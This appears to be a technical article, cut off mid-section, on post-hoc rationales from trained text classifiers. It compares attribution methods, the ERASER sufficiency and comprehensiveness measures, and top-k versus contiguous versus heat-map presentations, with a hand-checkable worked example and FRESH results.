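# Post-hoc rationales from trained text classifiers: top-k words, contiguous spans and heat maps compared

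## Attribution scores, rationales and how they are tested

A post-hoc rationale is a set of words from a text, offered as the reason a trained text classifier put that text in a particular category. "Post-hoc" means the explanation is produced after training, without changing the classifier. Most start from a feature attribution method, which gives each word a number, its attribution score, for its contribution to the prediction.

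The scores can be presented to readers in three forms. A top-k rationale consists of the k words with the highest scores, wherever they appear in the text. A contiguous rationale is the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score. A heat map shows the whole text and colours each word according to its score. Errors can arise at each stage. The scores may not match what the classifier used, keeping only k words may leave out some that mattered, and readers may misread the display.

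### From text to probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, describe the usual design. A neural network such as the language model BERT encodes the text, and a final layer turns the encoding into one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

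$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Attribution methods can explain either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the scores. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Reducing that difference by 2 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953 if the difference starts at 5, but from 0.731 to 0.269 if it starts at 1, which changes the prediction.

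### How a word gets its score

The most direct method is leave-one-out erasure, which scores a token by deleting it, running the classifier again, and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls.

$$s_i = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus x_i)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat{y}$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the full text, and $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without token $i$. Scoring a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs of the classifier. The method gives repeated evidence scores that are too low. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either alone is enough for a negative prediction, deleting one barely changes the classifier's output, so both score close to zero.

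Gradient times input requires less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. The method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, element by element, and sums the products to score the token. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail with a single-input network whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

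Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the one-input example the score is 1, as it should be. Computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

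LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A word's coefficient in this model is its score.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a text, one starts with no tokens, adds them one at a time, notes how much each token changes the output on arrival, and averages over every possible order of arrival. In a formula, with $N$ as the set of all n tokens and $v(S)$ as the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present:

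$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens of $S$ come before token $i$. "Awful" and "dreadful" now split the credit equally, because each comes before the other in half of the orderings. The number of orderings grows factorially with the length of the text, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from samples.

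Two well-founded methods can give different scores even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley method attributes half to each. The researchers concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

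Many networks already compute attention weights, which determine how much each token's internal representation contributes to the next step, so using them as scores takes almost no extra computation. The weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from a word that counts against it. Leave-one-out, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all produce signed scores, which are positive for support and negative for opposition. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) also tests scaled attention, which multiplies each weight by its gradient and so can take either sign.

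Most of these methods require a choice about how to represent an absent word. A program can delete the token, replace it with a neutral mask or set its embedding to zero, and the classifier's output may differ for each. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. One option is to replace the absent features with reference values, and another is to average the output over inputs that share the features still present. The two agree only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. The survey also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two top-k rationales for the same prediction can therefore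 differ considerably just because their scores came from different methods.

### From annotators' rationales to ERASER

Rationales were first used in text classification as training data. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified the label of each of 1,800 film reviews, an average of 8.55 per review. They made contrast copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

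Human rationales of this kind are incomplete by design, so a word that nobody marked may still be good evidence. Under the guidelines, annotators did not have to mark everything, and when four annotators were compared, their averages ranged from 5.02 to 11.36 phrases per review.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, gave the job of selection to a neural network and did without marked phrases in training. One component, the generator, picks words from the text, and a second, the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone. The two train together. Lei and colleagues wanted rationales to be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction, so they added a penalty to the prediction error:

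$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it does not. The first term charges for every selected word. The second charges for every switch between selected and unselected text, so five adjacent words in the middle of a review incur two charges and five scattered ones incur ten. On beer reviews, 96.3% of the words that the system picked for the rating of a beer's appearance came from sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. A comparison model based on attention reached 80.6%.

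In a select-then-predict model, the classifier receives only the tokens that an extractor has selected. The rationale is therefore the classifier's entire input, though it does not explain why the extractor chose those tokens. The extractor can use attribution scores, as in the FRESH system of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). According to Chan and colleagues, select-then-predict models typically do worse at the task than ordinary ones because they hide part of the input. Post-hoc extraction cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier still receives the full text, but it does not guarantee that the chosen words were the ones that mattered to the prediction.

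By 2020 researchers were testing rationales on different datasets with different measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) combined seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark, *ERASER*. Average input length ranges from 16 tokens for sentence pairs to 4,761 for medical articles. For several of the datasets they collected new annotations that mark all the supporting evidence. They also proposed common measures, some for agreement with the human rationales and some for how much the prediction depends on the rationale.

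### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those two groups of measures correspond to faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to distinguish clearly in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

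Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the sensible-looking maps accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can test its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

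Heat maps also rest on the assumption that each part of the text contributes independently of the others. The phrase "not bad" is an obvious difficulty, because "not" changes the effect of "bad". Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption because much of the literature relies on it, but say explicitly that they do not endorse it. They expect any explanation to fail on some inputs, since it simplifies the model, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is than collect counterexamples.

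### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual test of faithfulness is erasure: remove tokens and record how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures. With $r$ as the rationale and $x \setminus r$ as the text without it:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(r)$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the words that mattered should lower the predicted probability, while lower sufficiency is better because those words alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text. If the full text gives a probability of 0.95, the text without the rationale 0.40 and the rationale alone 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores can be negative. Negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than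 with the full text. Some later papers, including one by Chrysostomou and Aletras, normalise sufficiency and reverse its direction, so that higher is better.

A rationale can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, one that contains "awful" but leaves out "dreadful" may have excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the classifier can still make the same prediction from the remaining text.

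Both formulas need a definite set of tokens, so graded scores need a cutoff first. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by score, apply both formulas to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. The table below shows their values for film reviews. The last column is the area under a precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank the words that people had marked above the others.

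| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human rationales (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Simple gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME scores best on both erasure measures but agrees with people barely more than random scores do. Attention agrees with people most but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, not counting random scores. On short sentence pairs, attention did even worse, with a sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487 for random scores (lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder mixes information between tokens before the attention weights apply, so the weight on a position may not reflect the word there.

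LIME's lead calls for some caution because the method learns its scores from texts with words missing, and the erasure measures test scores on the same kind of text. More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for images that a network's output score may drop after a deletion simply because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. The same objection could apply to film reviews, since a handful of disconnected words is unlike a normal review.

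Researchers still use these measures much as DeYoung and colleagues defined them. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They computed SHAP scores for 200 test cases, kept the top 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens and masked the rest. They used the absolute change in probability, a small departure from the original formula. Sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens (about five in a case that fills the model's 512-token limit) and 0.128 with 10%, so keeping ten times as many tokens barely improved it. They then retrained the model with an added term meant to reduce social stereotypes. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs and the disparities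 between groups did not shrink, but sufficiency worsened to 0.160 at 1% and 0.180 at 10%.

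## One sentence explained as top words, a span and a heat map

A rationale depends on both the scores and the rule that selects its words. This example uses a ten-word sentence and an invented classifier, with figures simple enough to check by hand. It applies the two usual rules (top-k words and a contiguous span) and the heat map to the same scores.

### The two selection rules

Let a text have n tokens with attribution scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let k be the rationale length. The top-k rule picks the set of k tokens with the largest total score:

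$$R_{\text{top}} = \arg\max_{R \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\},\; |R| = k} \; \sum_{i \in R} s_i$$

The set of k tokens with the highest total score consists of the k highest-scoring tokens, because swapping a selected token for an unselected one with a higher score always raises the total. A program can therefore find the best set by sorting the scores, without comparing all the possible sets, of which there are 45 when choosing two tokens out of ten.

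The contiguous rule compares only unbroken windows of k tokens. If a is the position of a window's first token, the rule picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{1 \le a \le n-k+1} \; \sum_{i=a}^{a+k-1} s_i$$

There are n − k + 1 windows, which makes nine for two tokens out of ten. A program can total them all in one pass, because moving the window one place to the right drops one score and adds one:

$$W_{a+1} = W_a - s_a + s_{a+k}$$

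Every window is also a set of k tokens, so the best span can never have a higher total than the top-k rationale.

The FRESH system of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* uses both rules in this form. Applying them across a whole dataset instead of within each text gave about the same performance. Chan and colleagues describe selecting the top k% as the most common choice in the literature and mention the alternative of a score threshold, which lets the number of words vary from text to text. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), which turns attribution scores into written explanations, adds a rule between top words and a span that looks for high-scoring tokens that are close together but need not be neighbours. In "not really bad", such a rule could select "not" and "bad" and skip "really".

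### A classifier with one interaction

The sentence is "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", and the classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. A single number F, the positive logit minus the negative one, determines the probability:

$$F = -2\,[\text{bad}] + 3\,[\text{not and bad}] + 2\,[\text{lovely}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the words in it are present and 0 otherwise. "Bad" alone lowers the logit by 2. "Not" has no effect unless "bad" is also present, and then the pair adds 3. The full sentence has a logit of −2 + 3 + 2 = 3, which gives the positive class a probability of 0.953. An empty text has a logit of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

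Leave-one-out erasure deletes each word in turn and scores it by how far the logit falls. The logit is 3 for the full sentence, 0 without "not", 1 without "lovely" and 2 without "bad", so the words score 3, 2 and 1. Measuring the fall in probability instead gives 0.453, 0.222 and 0.072, which ranks the words the same way.

The Shapley values average each word's effect on the logit over all the orders in which the words can be added. "Not" adds 3 when it is added after "bad" and nothing when it is added before, and each case makes up half of the orders, so its average is 1.5. "Bad" lowers the logit by 2 when it is added before "not" and raises it by 1 when it is added after, an average of −0.5. "Lovely" always adds 2.

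| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 3 | 1.5 |
| bad | 1 | −0.5 |
| lovely | 2 | 2 |
| each of the other seven | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to the difference in logit between the full text and the empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to twice that, because deleting either "not" or "bad" removes the whole interaction, so its 3 points are counted in full for both words. The two methods also give "bad" opposite signs, though both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out counts "bad" as support for the positive prediction because removing it while "not" is present lowers the logit. Its Shapley value is negative because "bad" lowers the logit on average over all orderings.

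### Two words, chosen by each rule

With k = 2, the top-k rationale is {not, lovely} under both methods, but the spans differ. "Not bad" has the highest total under leave-one-out, 4, followed by "is not" with 3 and "is lovely" with 2. Under Shapley values, "is lovely" has the highest total, 2, followed by "is not" with 1.5 and "not bad" with 1.

The table shows the positive-class probability when the classifier is given only the rationale, and when it is given only the rest of the sentence. The last row adds "bad" to the top two words. The differences are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

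| Rationale | Selected by | Rationale only | Everything else | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, lovely | top-k, both methods | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.833 |
| not bad | contiguous, leave-one-out | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.222 | 0.072 |
| is lovely | contiguous, Shapley | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| not, bad, lovely | top-k with k = 3, leave-one-out | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.453 |

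"Is lovely" does better than "not bad" on both measures, although its leave-one-out total is only half as high. The same rule selected both spans, so the problem is in the scores. Leave-one-out counts the interaction between "not" and "bad" twice, which gives the phrase a total of 4. Deleting the whole phrase lowers the logit by only 1, which equals its Shapley total.

Shapley values cause a different problem for spans, because the highest-scoring span can cut a phrase in half. If the review were only "the acting is not bad", the best two-word span would be "is not", with a total of 1.5 against 1 for "not bad", because "bad" has a negative score. The classifier returns a probability of 0.5 when given only "is not", but 0.731 when given only "not bad", the same as for the full review.

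In the last row of the table, adding "bad" to the rationale lowers comprehensiveness from 0.833 to 0.453, even though the three words are everything the classifier uses and sufficiency is a perfect 0. Deleting only "not" and "lovely" leaves "bad" with nothing to cancel it, and the logit falls to −2. Deleting "bad" as well leaves seven neutral words and a logit of 0. The two-word rationale scores better because the classifier rates the text left after its removal as negative, not because it contains more of the evidence.

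This matters for methods that search for the greatest change in output. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) chooses the rationale length for each text by masking successively longer candidates and keeping the one that changes the model's output most. If the change is measured by the predicted class's probability, one of the options tested in the paper, the search would select "not" and "lovely" here and leave out "bad".

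### What is missing from each form

Without the rest of the sentence, the top-k rationale reads "not lovely", the opposite of what the review says about the music. The rule kept "not" but dropped the word it modifies. "Not" also has no effect on the sufficiency of 0.072, since "lovely" alone would give the same figure. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes phrases like "not bad" as a common difficulty for token attribution methods.

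A two-word span avoids that misreading but cannot contain evidence from both halves of the sentence. A span that includes "not", "bad" and "lovely" has to be seven tokens long, and four of them have a score of zero.

The heat map shows all ten words and their scores, but not the interaction. A second classifier that adds 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and 2 for "lovely" gives this sentence the same logit of 3 and every word the same Shapley value, so its heat map is identical. Readers therefore can't tell from the colours that deleting "bad" lowers the first classifier's logit from 3 to 2 but raises the second's from 3 to 3.5.

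The missing quantity is easy to calculate. Writing $v(S)$ for the logit when only the words in $S$ are present, the interaction between "not" and "bad" is

$$v(\{\text{not}, \text{bad}\}) - v(\{\text{not}\}) - v(\{\text{bad}\}) + v(\varnothing) = 1 - 0 + 2 + 0 = 3$$

For the additive classifier, the same expression is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 0. The Python library shapiq can estimate pairwise interactions for real classifiers. However, shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* plots these interactions in a separate network diagram and colours the sentence only by the scores of single words.

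The SHAP library puts some of this information into the heat map itself. According to SHAP's *text plot*, it can merge small groups of words with strong interactions into a single coloured block. In one film review, the thirteen tokens of "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." form one block with a score of 0.977 towards a positive prediction, so readers don't have to work out what "crap" contributes by itself. But a block does not always indicate an interaction, because SHAP also leaves a passage whole when it saves runs of the classifier by not testing every word separately. Another review on the same page contains a single block of 157 tokens.

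### From scores to colours

A heat map needs one number for each visible word, but many attribution methods, such as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, give a number for every dimension of a token's embedding, often several hundred. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of combining these numbers, the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If a token's embedding had only two dimensions, contributing 3 and −4, the mean would be −0.5, mild evidence against the class. The L2 norm would be 5, and because it can never be negative, the map could not show whether a word supports or opposes the class. Adding the numbers would give −1, which has the same sign as the mean and also preserves the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

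The next step combines the scores of word pieces into one score per word. BERT's vocabulary does not contain every word, so its tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents". FRESH adds up the attention weights of such pieces, *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores, and Mihaila takes the highest. Suppose the three pieces score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and an unsplit word elsewhere scores 0.5. "Ailments" then gets 0.9 by adding, 0.3 by averaging or 0.6 by taking the highest, and it ranks below the other word only with averaging. The choice therefore affects top-k rationales as well as heat maps.

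The program then scales the scores and converts them to colours. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for a widely used attribution library, divides each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in the text. For the example sentence, the Shapley values become 0.78 for "lovely", 0.59 for "not" and −0.20 for "bad", and the leave-one-out scores become 0.53, 0.80 and 0.27.

Captum then cuts off scores outside the range from −1 to 1, colours positive scores green and negative ones red, and darkens the colour as the score moves away from 0. "Bad" comes out pale red with Shapley values and pale green with leave-one-out scores. Without the division, "lovely" and "not", whose Shapley values are 2 and 1.5, would both be cut to 1 and get the same shade of green. Red is paler than green for scores of equal size. On a lightness scale where 100 is white, a score of −1 gives 60 and a score of +1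 gives 50.

Red marks opposing text in Captum's heat maps but supporting text in some others. SHAP uses red for text that raises the output and blue for text that lowers it. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses the same colours, as does shapiq, which also makes their opacity proportional to the score's absolute value.

Even a correctly coloured heat map can attach a score to the wrong text. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* calls heat maps of attention weights misleading because BERT-like models mix information between tokens. At the position of "bad", the network may already have computed something closer to "not bad", but the heat map would still colour only the word "bad".

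### Signs, ties and special tokens

Selection programs also need a rule for negative scores. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a library for comparing attribution methods, discards tokens with negative scores before selecting the rationale. In the example sentence, "bad" has a negative Shapley value, so it can never enter the rationale when Shapley values are used. Even at a nominal length of 100%, sufficiency stays at 0.072 and comprehensiveness at 0.833, whereas keeping every word would give 0 and 0.453.

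The rule can also leave nothing to select. Attanasio and colleagues apply six versions of their attribution methods to "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.92. Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input, gives all seven tokens negative scores for the positive class. The rationale is therefore empty, and the reported comprehensiveness is 0.00, as expected when there is nothing to remove. The other methods differ in the words they select. With k = 2, SHAP selects both occurrences of "great", while LIME selects "nap" and the exclamation mark. Ranking LIME's scores by absolute value would instead select "nap" and the second "great", even though that "great" has a score of −0.24.

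Absolute values instead show which words affect the output, regardless of direction. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out that the absolute value of a gradient shows how sensitive the class score is to small changes, but not the direction of a word's contribution. In the invented example, absolute Shapley values make "bad" the third word of the top-k rationale. They also raise the total of "not bad" from 1 to 2, the same as "is lovely", so the choice of span depends on how the program breaks ties.

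Mihaila breaks ties in favour of the earlier position in the text, which would select "not bad". With signed Shapley values and k = 3, the same rule would select the opening "the" as the third top word, since seven words score zero. Such ties are unlikely when a neural network produces scores with many decimal places, but common when scores are rounded or a method sets many of them to zero.

Mihaila compares attribution methods with human rationales and, like Attanasio and colleagues, excludes negative scores. On CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability, k was 15. Raw attention, which has no negative scores, recovered every word the annotators had marked. But only 21% of the words it selected were marked, which suggests that it selected more or less whole sentences. SHAP and LIME recovered 90% and 88% of the marked words, probably because the exclusion rule had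 removed some of them. So part of the measured gap between these methods may come from the exclusion rule rather than from how well the scores rank words.

Special tokens raise a similar problem. BERT adds markers at the start of a text and between its parts, and attention can give these markers weight even though they aren't words. FRESH leaves them out before making its selection. Captum's tutorial pads short reviews to seven tokens and shows the padding in the heat map, so "best film ever" appears with four extra tokens. These score exactly zero because the tutorial also uses padding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which gives no score to a token identical to its baseline. With a different baseline, padding could receive a nonzero score and enter the top k.

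### Scaling each text separately

Dividing by a text's own norm removes information about how strongly the classifier responded. A third classifier could have the same structure as the first but with every number in the formula for F a tenth as large. Its logit for the sentence would be 0.3 and its probability 0.574. Its scores would also be a tenth as large, so after the division its heat map would be identical to that of the first classifier, which made its prediction with 95% confidence.

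Captum prints the predicted probability beside each coloured text, so the reader can still see the difference there. It also prints a total attribution score, but the tutorial calculates that total after the division, so it would be 1.18 for both classifiers. The original Shapley values add up to 3 for one classifier and 0.3 for the other.

One remedy is to use the same colour scale for several texts. SHAP does this when it plots more than one text, and *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) uses a single scale across its heat maps so that readers can compare contributions between examples. On a scale from −2 to 2, "lovely" would have the strongest possible colour for the first classifier and a tenth of that intensity for the third. However, one very large score in any text makes all the other words pale, including words that decided the prediction for their own text. *DePass*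 (2025), whose method produces raw scores that add up to the output logit, avoids the choice by printing the raw and normalised scores side by side.

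## Top words and spans given to a second classifier and to human readers

One way to compare top-k and contiguous rationales is to hide the rest of the text and see how well a classifier or a person can label it from the selected words alone. In the 2020 paper *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Sarthak Jain, Sarah Wiegreffe, Yuval Pinter and Byron Wallace tested both classifiers and people, using a system called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). Their results come from BERT and the related models RoBERTa and SciBERT.

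### How FRESH works

FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier, the support model, on full texts and their labels. It uses this model only for its attribution scores. Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of score, gradients and attention weights. For attention, they took the weights in the network's second-to-last layer that link the marker at the start of the text to every other position.

An extractor then uses the scores to select either the top-k words or a contiguous span as the rationale. FRESH trains a separate classifier on the rationales and the original labels. At test time, this second classifier also receives only the rationale. For an 800-token film review and a rationale length of 30%, the support model processes all 800 tokens and the second classifier processes 240.

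The extractor can also be a neural network that learns to reproduce the rule's choices. This did not improve the results by itself, but it let the researchers add human rationales to the extractor's training. Adding them helped slightly on a dataset of biomedical abstracts but did not help on a dataset of reading comprehension questions.

### Which model the guarantee covers

The second classifier receives only the rationale, so it cannot have used any word outside it. This holds however poor the scores are, and Jain and colleagues state that the scores need not be faithful to the support model.

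For the same reason, the guarantee does not extend to the support model. Suppose a support model labels film reviews by the star rating in the last line, but its attention scores are highest for "dull" and "lifeless". The second classifier can learn to predict a negative label from those two words and get most reviews right. The rationale then contains the words the second classifier received, but omits the star rating the support model used. If the support model is a classifier already in use, FRESH does not explain it, because FRESH trains a new classifier instead.

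The selected words may be poor evidence even if the second classifier is very accurate. The support model processes the whole text before the extractor selects words, so the selection itself can reveal the prediction. If the scores favoured commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, the second classifier could learn to label reviews from punctuation alone. The guarantee also covers the rationale only as a set of words, which, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, does not explain how the second classifier combines them.

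Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), however, write in *Enjoy the Salience* that the better the second classifier performs, the more faithful the support model's rationales are. In their 2022 study of out-of-domain texts, they tested this claim and ranked five attribution methods by the second classifier's performance and by erasure measures on the unchanged support model. On test data from the same source as the training data, the rank correlation between the second classifier's performance and sufficiency was at least 0.69 for four datasets, but 0.16 for Amazon grocery reviews and −0.11 for Amazon digital music reviews. Correlations based on five methods are imprecise, but the second classifier's performance seems to be an unreliable guide to what the support model used.

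### Results for both forms

Jain and colleagues measured performance with macro F1. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The five datasets are SST (single sentences from film reviews), AGNews (news items in four topics), Evidence Inference (abstracts of medical trials), Movies (full film reviews) and MultiRC (passages with a question and a proposed answer that is true or false). For datasets with human rationales, the researchers set the rationale length to the average share of the text that those rationales covered, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For SST and AGNews, they used 20%. The resulting rationales have about three tokens for an average SST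 sentence and more than 200 for a film review.

The table shows the mean macro F1, with the lowest and highest result across random seeds in brackets.

| Dataset and rationale length | Full text | Attention, contiguous | Attention, top-k | Gradient, contiguous | Gradient, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.70 (0.69–0.72) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
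| AGNews, 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.85 (0.84–0.85) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.67 (0.62–0.68) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
| Movies, 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.63 (0.60–0.62) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

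One entry contains a mistake: the mean of 0.63 for attention spans on MultiRC lies outside its own range.

Jain and colleagues' figures hardly support their statement that top-k seems to perform "a bit better". With attention scores, top-k is ahead on AGNews and Movies, spans are ahead on Evidence Inference, and the other two datasets are tied. With gradient scores, spans are ahead on every dataset except AGNews. Averaged over all ten comparisons, spans score 0.776 and top-k 0.770. The ranges of the two forms are fully separate only with attention scores on AGNews, where top-k leads by 0.03.

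The choice of scores often affects the result more than the choice of rule. On SST, attention scores outperform gradient scores by 0.11 with spans and 0.13 with top words, while switching between spans and top words changes the result by at most 0.02.

The researchers call the full-text result an upper bound, and none of their mean scores exceeds it, but it is not a strict limit. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports an F1 of 0.971 on Yelp reviews for FRESH with top-k rationales from DeepLift, compared with 0.969 for the full text. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The lack of a classifier trained on random words is a more serious gap in the 2020 comparison. Results close to the full-text score on Movies may be largely due to the length of the rationales, since 200 tokens from almost anywhere in a review are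 likely to contain some opinion.

### Later runs with the same two rules

Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the experiment in 2021 on four of the five datasets, using attention scores. Top-k words scored higher than contiguous spans on all four: 0.83 against 0.82 on SST, 0.92 against 0.90 on AGNews, 0.82 against 0.79 on Evidence Inference and 0.75 against 0.70 on MultiRC. Their full-text classifiers scored 0.82 on Evidence Inference and 0.76 on MultiRC, higher than those of Jain and colleagues.

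In 2022, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested both rules on six sets of reviews, using more attribution methods. The table gives macro F1 on test data from the same source as the training data.

| Dataset and rationale length | Attention, contiguous | Attention, top-k | Gradient times input, contiguous | Gradient times input, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.763 |
| IMDB film reviews, 2% | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
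| Yelp, 10% | 0.817 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.705 |
| Amazon digital music, 20% | 0.601 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.519 |
| Amazon groceries, 20% | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| Amazon musical instruments, 20% | 0.522 | 0.621 | 0.534 | 0.456 |

Top-k words perform better than spans on all six datasets when attention is used to select them, and spans perform better on all six with gradient times input. Scaled attention and DeepLift follow the same pattern as plain attention. The paper also claims a large gain from spans for Integrated Gradients, but most of the figures in that column duplicate those of other methods, so the claim has little support.

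Noise in the scores could explain why the better rule depends on the method. If a method scores many irrelevant words highly, they fill its top-k rationale. A span's total averages out some of the errors, and its words at least form a phrase. If the scores are accurate, a span does worse because it must include the filler between useful words. The figures fit this explanation, though the experiments do not test it directly. Gradient times input has a lower top-k result than attention on every dataset, and on IMDB its top-k rationales give an F1 of 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common labels.

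### Encouraging phrases during training

FRESH imposes contiguity with a fixed rule after training the support model. Lei and colleagues had instead built a preference for phrases into training, through their penalty on switches between selected and unselected text. When Jain and colleagues ran that system for comparison, they adjusted the penalty so that length costs nothing up to a target:

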